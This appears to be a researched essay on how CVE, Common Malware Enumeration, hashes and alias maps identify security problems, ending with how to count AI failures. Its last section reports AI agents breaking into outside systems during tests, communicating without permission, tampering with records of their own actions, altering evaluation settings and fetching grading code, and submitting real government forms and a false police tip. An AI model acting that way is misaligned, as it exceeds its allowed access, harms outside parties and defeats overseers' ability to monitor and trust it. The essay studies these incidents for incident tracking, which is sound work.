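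Assigning a number can be quick because it does not require a full analysis. HSSEDI describes the CVE team's rule of thumb of spending at most five minutes looking for each missing piece of information. A CARO name, by contrast, required working out which family the malware belonged to. Working quickly leads to errors. HSSEDI warned that when one vulnerability had several numbers, users would waste effort on problems they had already dealt with. It also estimated that under its proposals CVE would miss about six cases a year in which products shared vulnerable code, leaving users of some of those products unaware that they were at risk.

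Organisations also differ in how readily they assign CVE numbers, so the total is a poor measure of how insecure software is. Epoch AI notes that after the Linux project began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024, it gave them to thousands of bug fixes carried over to older versions. Poleg counts 9,919 CVE records published in July 2026, against 3,933 a year earlier, and cautions that such counts measure reporting activity. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that the number of CVEs published from January to April was 46 percent above forecast, almost entirely because two organisations had greatly increased their output.

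### Doubts at the launch

CVE opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 approved entries and 320 candidates. The following month, members of the Firewall Wizards mailing list discussed whether it would work. Marcus Ranum, the head of the intrusion detection company Network Flight Recorder, thought replacing readable text with numbers would make products harder to use. He imagined an alert that identified an attack only as "the old CVE-1999-0002". He preferred one that described the attack and put the number in brackets.

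Ranum also said that a company would have to use its own code if it wanted to check for a vulnerability without telling its competitors, and he feared that the common scheme would soon fail as a result. Although his company had a representative on CVE's board, he did not plan to rewrite his company's alerts unless there was "a huge demand for it", and he expected other companies to wait and see. Another member of the list, Bill Royds, complained that the board included academics and developers but no users.

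Ted Doty, of the scanner company Internet Security Systems (ISS), regretted that CVE lacked the structure of a database. For example, his customers liked to ask for all the high-risk checks that might affect one operating system, and CVE could not sort its entries this way. But he considered a common tag a "pretty decent win", and his company was already making its scanner searchable by CVE number.

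Some of those who objected treated CVE as a taxonomy, the word used in the discussion's title. Anton Aylward suggested it was closer to a concordance, a book that cross-references words in different versions of the Bible. Adam Shostack, a member of CVE's board, gladly accepted the comparison.

Ranum had changed his position by May 2001. *A common language for security vulnerabilities* (Taylor, 2001) quotes him as calling it "critical" for intrusion detection products to report vulnerabilities in a common language, and lists his company's product among those using CVE names. His worry about readability was easy to resolve in the way he had suggested. A "CVE-compatible" product had to let users search by CVE name, include the name in its output and supply a mapping from its own entries, but it could keep its own descriptions. Private checks posed little problem either, since CVE set out to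 list only publicly known vulnerabilities and a company could keep its own codes for anything else.

Doty's objection lasted longer. CVE did not become the kind of database he wanted, and other organisations built databases on top of it. One was the ICAT Metabase, run by the US standards agency NIST, where users could look up a CVE number and find the fix. CVE records gained more fields over time, and they must now name at least one product that is or may be affected. The number was well established by the time these fields were added, so disagreements about them no longer threatened its use.

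### Why companies used the number

Martin reports that by June 2001, 32 organisations were building more than 50 products or services that used CVE names. He worked for MITRE and was promoting CVE, but his explanation of how people used the names does not depend on the exact figures.

An intrusion detection system can report an attack along with the CVE numbers of the vulnerabilities that the attack exploits. An administrator can look for those numbers in the latest results from a scanner, even one from another company, to see whether any machine is vulnerable. If one is, the administrator can use the same number to find the software supplier's fix. Without a common number, the administrator has to match names at each step. Jackson (2000), in *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats*, reported that it was impossible to apply a fix without being sure which problem was involved.

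Antivirus users had less need for shared names, because the product that detected a virus usually removed it too. A vulnerability scanner generally finds flaws in somebody else's software, which only the supplier of that software can repair. The scanner company's customers therefore need a name that is also used outside the scanner.

Customers could also use CVE to choose between products. Taylor advised them to ask how many CVEs a tool covered, and expected compatible products to sell better as more buyers understood the list. Companies with good coverage had a reason to cite CVE numbers, and leaving them out made a product hard to compare. Large customers later added pressure. NIST recommended CVE to US government agencies in 2002, and the CVE Program reports that a June 2004 US Defense Information Systems Agency order for security applications required products that used CVE.

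Adopting CVE was also easy because a company only had to add a number beside its own name. It did not have to rename anything or admit that a competitor's name was better, as antivirus companies would have had to do.

Software suppliers, who had to admit to flaws in their own products, were slower to adopt CVE names than the security companies were. Martin found in 2001 that CVE names were missing mainly from suppliers' announcements and download sites. He hoped that requests from users would change this. Under the current rules, suppliers that assign their own CVE numbers must cite them in their security notices. They also get the first chance to number vulnerabilities in their products, which gives them some control over how the public first hears of a problem.

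A shared number is much less useful when only one company has to act. HSSEDI gives the example of a flaw in a company's own website, which can be repaired without customers installing anything. CVE did not number such flaws in 2016. The current rules allow numbers for services that run entirely on the supplier's machines, and an organisation may not treat a product's use of cloud computing or AI as the only reason to assign or refuse a number. The rules recommend a number when a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or when someone other than the supplier has to act or assess the risk.

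### A separate catalogue for kinds of weakness

Baker and colleagues credited much of CVE's progress to leaving out a taxonomy, though they admitted that this "drastically reduces the direct utility" of the list. Aylward had pointed out in the 1999 discussion that users ask two kinds of question. An administrator wants to know which vulnerabilities affect a particular system, and a CVE number helps with that. Someone trying to prevent future vulnerabilities wants to know which flaws resemble each other and why they occur, which requires grouping the flaws into classes.

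MITRE keeps those classes in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Developers can use it to decide which mistakes to look for in their code or cover in training. A CVE record must state the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably with a CWE class, and it may list several. Since August 2026, an organisation that does not yet know the type can publish the record and add the type later, so disagreement over the class does not delay the CVE number.

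CWE has the problems that made Mann and Christey avoid a taxonomy. In a critical blog post, *Has CWE Jumped the Shark?*, jericho reports that 265 of 965 CWE entries, or 27 percent, had no known vulnerability filed under them. Some of these entries may still describe mistakes that programmers make, because not every vulnerability has a CWE class. But CWE also divides some subjects much more finely than others. CWE-319 covers any transmission of sensitive information without encryption, while the unused CWE-5 covers the same mistake in J2EE, a single Java platform. CWE-33 is for attacks that use several dots in a file path to escape from a folder, although most such attacks need only two.

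CWE is a hierarchy of broad and narrow classes, so two analysts can choose different levels for the same vulnerability. If one files a J2EE flaw under CWE-5 and the other under CWE-319, their counts by class will differ. The same could happen with Log4Shell.

A new class may also go unused. CWE-1427 covers software that fails to stop untrusted input from changing the instructions given to a large language model. When jericho wrote the post, it was the newest class and such flaws were already common, but the National Vulnerability Database had filed none under it.

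## Common Malware Enumeration: the CVE design applied to malware

Common Malware Enumeration (CME) applied CVE's design to malware, but MITRE issued the last CME number less than sixteen months after the public launch. The numbers contained nothing about type or family, MITRE ran CME for the same US government sponsor as CVE, and most of the large antivirus companies sat on its board. CVE's plain numbers had spread across the industry, while companies' malware names never matched under CARO, which put a classification into every name. CME's short life suggests that avoiding classification does not by itself explain CVE's success.

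The plan became public in November 2004, in a reply to a system administrator's open letter to the antivirus companies. Staff of the Department of Homeland Security, McAfee, Microsoft, Symantec and Trend Micro signed the reply, and the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-run monitoring service, printed it in *MultiPlatform/MultiBrowser Java Vuln, Yo! Microsoft!, Open Letter To Anti-Virus Software Companies*. The signatories admitted that there was a lot of malware and that telling similar programs apart could be slow. They therefore planned to start with only the major threats, according to Virus Bulletin's *Synchronized malware identification for the new year* (2004).

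### How an outbreak got its number

Jimmy Kuo of McAfee and Desiree Beck of MITRE described the design just before the launch in *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative* (2005). A CME number had the form CME-N, where N was at first between 1 and 999. A computer picked the numbers at random so that nobody could guess the next one and assign it to their own discovery. CME numbers also left out the year. According to MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration Initiative Press Q&A*, users of CVE had drawn wrong conclusions from the year in its numbers. CME identifiers therefore carried less meaning than CVE's. As with any serial number, the drawback was that nobody could tell from the identifiers whether CME-123 and CME-124 were related, as Seltzer pointed out.

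The numbers were short so that antivirus companies could add them to their own malware names. One product might report an outbreak as NewOutbreak.A!M-555 and another as OldFamily.CC!M-555, and a customer with both products would see that the two names referred to the same malware. Companies could keep their own names, and using the number was optional.

Each number covered a "threat", meaning all the files in one outbreak. Kuo and Beck's example was Nimda, a 2001 worm that broke into web servers with a malicious string of bytes, copied a file to them, sent itself out by email and added code to web pages. Antivirus companies normally detected and named such files one by one, but CME would have given all of Nimda's parts a single number.

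Only members of a trusted group, mostly antivirus companies, could request a number. The process had four steps:

1. A member decided that some new malware was serious and had no number yet, and uploaded a sample to MITRE's server.
2. The server issued a number at once and sent the sample to the other members.
3. The server then stopped issuing numbers automatically for two hours, in case other members were about to submit the same malware.
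4. If another sample arrived during those two hours, the members compared it with the first. They either put it under the existing number or overrode the halt to get a new one.

### What counted as one threat

CME had no taxonomy, but it still needed rules for counting threats. *The CME Process* (Beck, 2006) set out draft rules. Any difference in the code, even a single byte, required a new number, so malware that used a different network port was a new threat. Compressing the same malware differently did not make it a new threat, and neither did text that the malware generated at random, such as email subject lines. A file that the malware downloaded got the same number as the malware. However, files that the attacker put on the download site more than 48 hours after the outbreak began got no number, because the set of files had to stop growing.

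CME left out classification, but that did not settle how much malware one number should cover. Its rules divided some outbreaks very finely. Beck calculated that the Bagle activity on 1 March 2005 alone would have needed five numbers. But CME-540 covered dozens of different programs that exploited one Windows vulnerability, because they were a serious threat only when taken together.

Two numbers that MITRE issued on 14 August 2006, CME-482 and CME-762, show how the scheme could help people match different companies' names for the same threat. MITRE's *News & Events (2006 Archive)* (2006) lists the names that 14 companies gave to each threat. Fortinet and Microsoft both called the family Graweg, but Fortinet's Graweg.A was Microsoft's Graweg.B, and Fortinet's Graweg.B was Microsoft's Graweg.A. Anyone who matched the names by eye would have got both pairs wrong, whereas matching them by CME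 number gave the correct pairs. The numbers were less help to customers of ESET, Kaspersky, McAfee, Panda and Symantec, because each of those companies used one name for both threats, so a customer could not tell from an alert which number applied.

Beck also conceded that people with a malware sample would not necessarily be able to find its CME number. Unlike a vulnerable product, malware has no version field to look up, so someone had to compare samples, and only members could get those samples from MITRE.

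### From launch to archive

CME opened to the public on 5 October 2005, with 23 numbers already assigned. Roberts (2005) reported in *Malware Naming Plan Gets Chilly Reception* that the CME presentation that day, at the Virus Bulletin conference in Dublin, turned into an argument. Bontchev, the co-designer of the CARO scheme, called CME "impossible to achieve". He said that 73 percent of vulnerabilities had no CVE number when he last looked, and asked how MITRE would cope with the much larger number of viruses. FitzGerald, who had joined CME, replied that members would restrain themselves and could not submit even 20 or 30 samples a month. Others in the audience objected that companies could join only by invitation.

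CME-151 was the first number issued as an outbreak was starting. It identified a version of the Sober worm that appeared the same week. MITRE's *News & Events (2005 Archive)* (2005) records that F-Secure and Norman both cited the number on 6 October.

CME's greatest success came in early 2006 with CME-24, its identifier for a worm that was due to delete files on infected computers on 3 February. Researchers at the Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis found at least 17 names for the worm. MITRE's *Industry News Coverage (2006 Archive)* (2006) lists dozens of news stories that mentioned the CME number. *Le Monde* put it in a headline, and several American outlets called it the worm's "official name". Alex Shipp of the email security company MessageLabs reported that customers had found the number helpful.

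Even so, many of the same stories called the worm Kama Sutra, after the subject line of one of its emails. India had more infections than any other country, but its computer emergency response team left out the CME number when it renewed its warnings. Beck admitted that CME-24 was "very functional" but "not very sexy" (The Register, *Virus names likely a lost cause*, 2006).

In November 2006 MITRE extended the scheme from outbreaks to the most widespread malware in general, though it expected companies to submit only a handful of cases. Its news pages announce only one number after that, CME-711. MITRE's *News & Events (2007 Archive)* (2007) dates it to 20 January 2007 and lists the names 17 companies gave the malware, an early version of the Storm worm. *CME RIP* (Seltzer, 2008) reports that the list had 39 entries in May 2008 and that CME-711 was still the latest.

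### Testing the explanations

When MITRE archived the CME site, it said in *News & Events* that attackers had moved since late 2006 from worldwide outbreaks to more local and targeted attacks, so the public had much less need for common names. The timing fits this explanation, and Seltzer, who had no reason to protect the project, also saw hundreds or thousands of small outbreaks replacing large ones. But large outbreaks were already in decline when CME launched. Seltzer (2006), in *CME Malware Naming System Never Had a Chance*, estimated that 2005 had no more than ten significant outbreaks.

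The change in malware also does not explain why MITRE couldn't number the small outbreaks. The reason is probably the one Bontchev gave in Dublin. From April 2005, when the server opened, to January 2007, CME issued fewer than two numbers a month. By 2008 Kaspersky was receiving tens of thousands of unique samples a day. CVE also had to cope with growth, but the company that makes a vulnerable product knows the product and can often help assign the number. The author of a virus will not help, so CME depended on competing companies to compare samples.

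Voluntary use is a weaker explanation, because CVE was also voluntary and had spread before the US government began recommending it. Adoption of CME was patchy. Of the 17 companies' names for CME-711, only those from McAfee, Microsoft and Panda included the number, although other companies cited CME numbers in their online encyclopedias. Kuo and Beck had argued that companies might have good reasons to use different names at the start of an outbreak, but not 48 hours later. They hoped that customers would press companies to use the numbers. Customers had asked for CVE numbers, but there is little sign that they asked for CME numbers.

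Early complaints were about missing links. A volunteer at the SANS Internet Storm Center looked up CME-681, another version of Sober, and found a list of companies' names but no links to their analyses. The volunteer noted in *the question is not 'why should we have CME IDs?'* that an alert for the worm from Secunia, a security company, did have them. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought the lack of links made CME essentially worthless, "just another name and number without references". Julie Connolly of MITRE replied in the comments on Schneier's *CME in Practice* (2005) that CVE had started the same way and that there had been little to link to at first. MITRE added the links on 19 December 2005, eleven weeks after the launch. They may have helped with CME-24 a month later, but CME still came to a halt afterwards.

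Delays did more damage. The server could issue a number in moments, but a company first had to decide that an outbreak was serious enough, which Seltzer estimated could take hours. By then the companies had published their own names. Before the launch, Vincent Weafer of Symantec warned that a number might not be available for the first hours or even days (Roberts, 2005, *US-CERT Malware Naming Plan Faces Obstacles*). CME-681 is dated 22 November 2005, a day after the outbreak took off.

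CME-24 supports this explanation because its timing was unusual. The worm deleted nothing until a fixed date, and at least one news site was using the number by 26 January, eight days before that date, so people had time to learn the number while it could still help them. CME-24 also received far more press coverage than most malware, which may have mattered as much as the delay. CVE numbers have an advantage here because they can be assigned before the public hears of a vulnerability, as the one for Log4Shell was.

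A late number would still have been useful if people had needed it for a long time. Weafer expected CME numbers to be a point of reference for months and years. But MITRE's *About CME* describes a record with the number, a description that included the other names, and the date, but no fix. From December 2005 a reader could follow a link to an antivirus company's page and sometimes find a fix there, but that company's customers already had a product that removed the malware. Hap Cluff, the head of IT for the city of Norfolk, Virginia, told Roberts, "I don't care what they name them as long as they kill those suckers", though he expected the numbers to help him answer users' questions. A manager at Bank of America, which ran several antivirus products and had separate teams for its internal network and its perimeter, thought the numbers might help operations staff.

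The lack of a fix is probably the most important difference between CME and CVE. Administrators use a CVE number to get from one company's scanner to another company's patch, and may need it until every machine is patched. People used a CME number mostly to tell that two alerts were about the same thing, which was valuable for a few days during a large outbreak. When large outbreaks became rare, people had less reason to use the numbers. Two schemes are too few to prove that the lack of a fix mattered most, since they also differed in volume and speed. But they are enough to show that avoiding classification does not by itself make a number spread.

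### File hashes

Analysts who need to identify a particular file now use its hash, a value calculated from every byte in the file and designed so that two different files are extremely unlikely to match by accident. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash usually written as 64 letters and digits. Anyone who has the file can calculate the same hash without waiting in a queue, consulting a committee or sending the malware to a competitor. Hashes therefore avoid CME's problems with speed and volume.

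Changing one byte of a file produces a completely different hash, so a hash can show whether two people have exactly the same file but not whether two different files are versions of the same malware. The table compares hashes with CME numbers under Beck's draft rules.

| Situation | CME number | File hash |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies have identical copies of a file | Same number | Same hash |
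| An attacker compresses the same malware in a different way | Same number | Different hashes |
| An attacker changes the network port in the code | Different numbers | Different hashes |
| Malware downloads a second file on the first day of an outbreak | One number for both files | One hash for each file |
| Malware from two outbreaks downloads the same file | Two numbers for the file | One hash for the file |

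An attacker can therefore get a new hash with almost no effort. Some malware has no file to hash. The Code Red worm of 2001 ran in memory without saving anything to disk, and Slammer, in 2003, fitted into a single packet of network traffic. With MD5, an older hashing method, an attacker can also create two different files that have the same hash.

MITRE moved its work on Common Malware Enumeration (CME) into a successor, Malware Attribute Enumeration and Characterization (MAEC), which is a report format rather than a list of numbers. A sample MAEC record identifies a file by its MD5 hash and its size, 25,536 bytes. A separate field gives the malware's name as "Zeus 1.3", with "medium" confidence. The analyst can be unsure of the name, or change it later, without casting doubt on which file the record describes.

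### Alias maps for families and hacking groups

People still rely on alias maps to talk about malware families. G DATA lists eleven other names for EternalPetya, including NotPetya, ExPetr and Nyetya, and warns that there are more. An alias map can easily handle many names if they all refer to one thing, but G DATA also found single names that analysts used for several families at once.

This happens, Harley explained in 2010, because a detection name may reflect how a program spreads or its role in an attack rather than its code family. In his invented example, one company's W32/Nastymalware.A need not be the same malware as another's Troj/Nastymalware.A. An alias map can record that two such names overlap, but a reader who has a sample under the first name still won't know whether the second applies.

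Security companies have the same trouble with hacking groups. The group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is Cozy Bear to CrowdStrike, and other companies have called it APT29 or UNC2452. In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a map between their names. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* presents the map as a way to translate between names and explicitly not as a single standard. According to CrowdStrike (2025), analysts from both companies had by then reconciled their names for more than 80 groups. For example, they agreed that Microsoft's Secret Blizzard and CrowdStrike's Venomous Bear were the same Russian-linked group.

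Matching groups takes more judgement than matching files. Investigators infer that a group exists from the attacks they have seen, and each company sees different attacks. CrowdStrike says companies are often looking at different parts of one puzzle, or at different puzzles. Two companies may therefore define groups that overlap without being identical, and a new investigation can split a group or merge it with another.

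Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* objects that, even with the map, there is still no public taxonomy independent of the companies. It quotes Microsoft and CrowdStrike's view that a universal standard "is not practical and may not be possible". Microsoft had said that Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks would contribute to the map. In July 2026, Google started to introduce a single naming system of its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) explains that it replaces two systems that had developed separately at Mandiant and Google's Threat Analysis Group. Anyone who keeps an alias map now has to add the new names and keep the old ones, because years of earlier reports still use them.

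## What counts as one AI failure

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests of its hacking ability. The incidents involved seven test runs, but Anthropic counted four of the runs as one incident because the same test had led to attacks on the same target. It attributed the models' conduct to two forms of misalignment, which it called "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". The same outside partner had built all the tests, and each time a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet when their instructions said they were not. A reader could reasonably count seven failures by test run, four by incident, two by form of misalignment, or one by the setup problem common to all the tests.

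The totals differ because an identifier could attach to several kinds of thing:

- An event happens at a particular time. Each of Anthropic's four incidents is an event.
- A repeated behaviour is something an AI system tends to do. Recklessness, in Anthropic's sense, means carrying on with a task even when this could cause harm. A model can do that in many events, and also in simulations that affect nobody.
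- A flaw, for the purpose of counting, is the condition that makes the failure possible. It can be in the model or in the software around it, where the misconfiguration was.
- A cause in training is whatever led the model to acquire the behaviour. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training data and found no single root cause.

Events are the easiest of these to establish, because logs usually show that a break-in took place. Somebody has to run the model many times to establish a behaviour. A flaw in the surrounding software is often easy to find, but a flaw in the model is a pattern spread across billions of numbers, and researchers can seldom locate it.

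### How the AI Incident Database counts

The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives each event an incident number. Each press report also has its own number, and editors either file it under an existing incident or open a new one. Incident 4, for example, groups the database's reports of a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Incident 6 is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted a series of offensive messages in 2016. Those messages share one incident number, although each was a separate output.

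McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed two further categories in their 2022 paper on the database. An "issue" is a harm that an AI system could cause but is not yet known to have caused. Reports of issues had accumulated in the editors' queue because they described no event. A "variant" is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Editors list it under the earlier incident instead of giving it a new number, and they do not require a press report. The category suits systems that can cause similar harm thousands of times.

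The definition of a variant is a rule for counting incidents. The part about harm is easy to apply because incident reports normally describe the harm. But editors also have to decide whether two incidents had the same causes, and the causes are what they are least likely to know. Anthropic, for example, could not fully explain the biased reasoning even with access to its own training data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

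In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack.

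Those figures are estimates. METR had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied on AI systems to read most of the material. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. METR also notes that some of the agents it counted as joining the attack may have taken part only briefly. Counting by agent therefore requires a rule for how much an agent has to do to be included.

The event's start and end are uncertain. OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation as 26 June to 13 July, to cover the incident, which began with test runs on 7 July, and the activity that led up to it. OpenAI chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, and 13 July because it was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR looked almost entirely at 7 July onwards, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents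 hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI asked METR to examine. On either set of dates, the investigation left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May and what agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

One of those later events happened on 19 July. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This could be a continuation of the break-in, because the agents used what earlier ones had done, or equally a second event, because the target and the date were different.

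Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, objected to the dates the investigation covered. One asked why the investigators had not looked at other times agents had compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's stated reasons for choosing those dates make sense if the subject is the attack on Hugging Face. But the choice also meant that OpenAI, whose agents had caused the trouble, decided how much of it outsiders would examine.

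### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's second disclosure of the autumn, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), covers much less serious events and sorts them by behaviour. Anthropic's models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on fetching web pages. The company did not name the organisations concerned, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

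Journalists reported some of the missing details. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, describes an Anthropic model, not one of the company's most advanced, assigned to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the US State Department's live site and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), one dated from May and the other 19 from August, and the department had processed none of them when reviewers found the activity.

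A different Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The tip and the visa applications both match the description "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have", so a list of behaviours could put all 21 submissions under one item. A list of events would keep the tip separate because it involved a different model, month and authority.

AIID's editors could also disagree about whether the visa applications count as an incident. Nobody was hurt, and the database counts an event as a near harm only if it could readily have led to harm, which isn't obvious for incomplete forms. If the May application did qualify as an incident, the 19 in August would probably be variants of it.

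The choice matters once companies must report failures, because a company has to know whether to file one report or several. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the administration took a more active stance after Anthropic's disclosure.

### Five ways to count the same cases

The table shows five possible rules applied to the two cases. An event here is one connected stretch of activity against one main target, and the August visa applications are assumed to have been connected.

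| One item for each | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 1, or 2 with the actions of 19 July | 2 |
| Agent | About 700, or about 1,200 with those that only exchanged messages | Between 2 and 20 |
| Affected party | At least 3 | 1 |
| Behaviour | 3 | 1 |
| Flaw | At least 1 in the surrounding software, unknown in the models | At least 1 in the surrounding software, unknown in the model |

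The affected parties in the first case are Hugging Face, OpenAI and a customer of the cloud company Modal whose rented computing environment the agents had got into. The three behaviours are communicating without permission, breaking into outside systems and tampering with records of their own actions, which METR found clear evidence of in at least 96 transcripts. Someone else could divide the behaviours more finely. The number of agents behind the visa applications is a range because Cross and EconoTimes do not say how many runs produced them. The range assumes a separate run in each month and no more than one run per application.

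Counting events is useful for matching reports or checking whether something is already known, but it doesn't measure size. By this count, the visa applications would rank as a bigger problem than the break-in, unless each action on 19 July counts as a separate event.

Counting agents shows the size of an incident and gives a developer some idea of how much activity its monitoring has to handle. However, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are not 700 independent signs of how the models behave, because they were in contact with each other and many joined after reading what others had posted. Separate test runs are better evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. Readers could not work out that rate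 from a record of "one incident".

The number of affected parties matters to whoever has to notify them or repair the damage, but a single event can affect many. In one of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. A count by affected party would make this incident look far worse than the one in which four runs attacked the same target. It would also leave out any failure that a developer caught before it affected an outsider.

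Researchers who want to know whether models are becoming more reckless need to count behaviours, as do the people who design the training. The total depends heavily on how the behaviours are worded. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) calls the first of the two alignment problems "motivated reasoning". Nine days later, the company called it "biased reasoning". Someone listing behaviours from both documents could easily count it twice.

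A count of flaws is the most useful count for repairs, at least when the flaws are in ordinary software. Anthropic restricted its models' access to the live internet during testing after it found the visa applications, but this does not change what a model would do if it found another route. In the AISI test, the institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The misconfiguration that Anthropic blamed for its own four incidents was therefore not involved, yet the model still did things it should not have done. A list that recorded only the misconfiguration, and marked it as fixed, would understate the risk.

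### Where CVE's counting rules break down

CVE usually counts two vulnerabilities as separate if a developer can fix one without fixing the other. This test works for the software around an AI model. For example, OpenAI's agents could exchange messages because a shared system for installing software did not keep its users apart, and OpenAI could fix that without changing anything else. But a public identifier would have limited value if only OpenAI had to act.

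The test is much harder to apply inside a model. A programmer can change a line of code and check that the other bugs are still there, whereas further training changes many behaviours at once, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Anthropic found that adding training exercises aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training. The exercises may also have reduced recklessness, in which case the two problems would not be independent.

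CVE's defaults for doubtful cases give odd results when applied to AI models. When in doubt, CVE gives one number to problems that may need a single fix, but separate numbers to products that may share code. Someone who applied both defaults strictly would put nearly everything wrong with a model under one number and give every model a different number. Readers would then learn little more from the number than from the model's name.

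The second default does at least settle whether a trick that gets round the safeguards of five companies' models is one flaw or five. Under CVE's rules it would normally be five, because outsiders have no evidence that the models share the part that fails. Models that different companies built from the same published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could be an exception. Five identifiers would make sense to the five developers, each of which has to change its own model, but they would hide that one discovery affected all five models.

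Similar behaviour at several companies is common enough to matter here. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Cross compares Anthropic's visa applications to OpenAI's disclosure in September that agents had dealt unexpectedly with the websites of the US Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agents acted in similar ways, but that doesn't prove the models have the same flaw.

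#### Results that change from run to run

Suppose that a behaviour appears in a fraction p of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no sign of it in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At the AISI test's failure rate of 9/43, a second tester who made ten runs would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and might conclude that the report was mistaken.

Chance also affects individual transcripts. One model in Anthropic's September assessment, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it realized that the systems were real. When researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most cases. An entry based only on the original run would have made the model look more careful than it was.

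CVE already covers software bugs that appear only now and then, for example when two operations happen to overlap, so randomness does not make it impossible to number AI failures. A programmer can still find the faulty code behind such a bug and show that it explains the failures. An entry for a model would instead have to record how often the failure occurs and the exact test used, and two testers with slightly different tests could not be sure that they were measuring the same flaw.

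#### Fixes that only lower the rate

Anthropic simulated the situation in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models' behavior could count as the old flaw, partly fixed, or as a new flaw in a new model, depending on how a flaw is defined. CVE's rule for incomplete fixes allows either answer, but it assumes that a complete fix will eventually exist.

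There is no particular rate below which a flaw counts as gone. If further training brought the 30 percent down to one run in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A developer could close the entry in good faith after a hundred clean runs and still have the problem. With tens of thousands of agents running, as there were at OpenAI in July, a rate of one in a thousand would still produce dozens of cases.

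#### Models that nobody else can examine

CVE records rely on version numbers that outsiders can check, but several of the models in these cases never had a public version. Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unnamed research model, alongside two models with product names. METR uses OpenAI's description, "highly-persistent internal model", for the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The investigators could not run it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. An outsider who found the same behaviour in a later OpenAI model could not test whether it was the same flaw.

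Public models can also change without a change of name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. Users saw the same model name throughout. A flaw record for "GPT-4o" would have been right on some days that month and wrong on others. Developers could solve this part of the problem by publishing a version label for every change, since they already need to know which model they are running.

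#### Failures in tests

The results for Mythos 5 and its successors come from a simulation, so under AIID's rules they describe an issue, not an incident. The lack of harm is no reason to refuse them an identifier, since CVE numbers a vulnerability whether or not anyone has exploited it. But a demonstration of a software vulnerability normally works the same way outside the laboratory, while a model may act differently when it thinks it is being tested. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30 percent figure means for the real world.

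Tests and real events also overlap. The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both began as tests and ended up on other people's systems. A scheme that excluded everything that happened in testing would have missed both.

### Numbering the events anyway

These objections apply to numbering flaws, and most of them don't apply to numbering events. The break-in at Hugging Face happened, regardless of what the agents would do in a rerun. OpenAI can withdraw the model or train a better one without changing the events of July. People can assign an identifier to an event without settling whether two companies' models share a flaw, or why a model behaved as it did.

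Anthropic has shown on a small scale that this can work. Its September assessment labels the four incidents A to D. The company had disclosed the first three in July and found the fourth in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It gave the fourth incident a letter before investigating it as closely as the others, and did not have to revise the other three. But the letters apply only within that report, and another company could use the same letters for something else.

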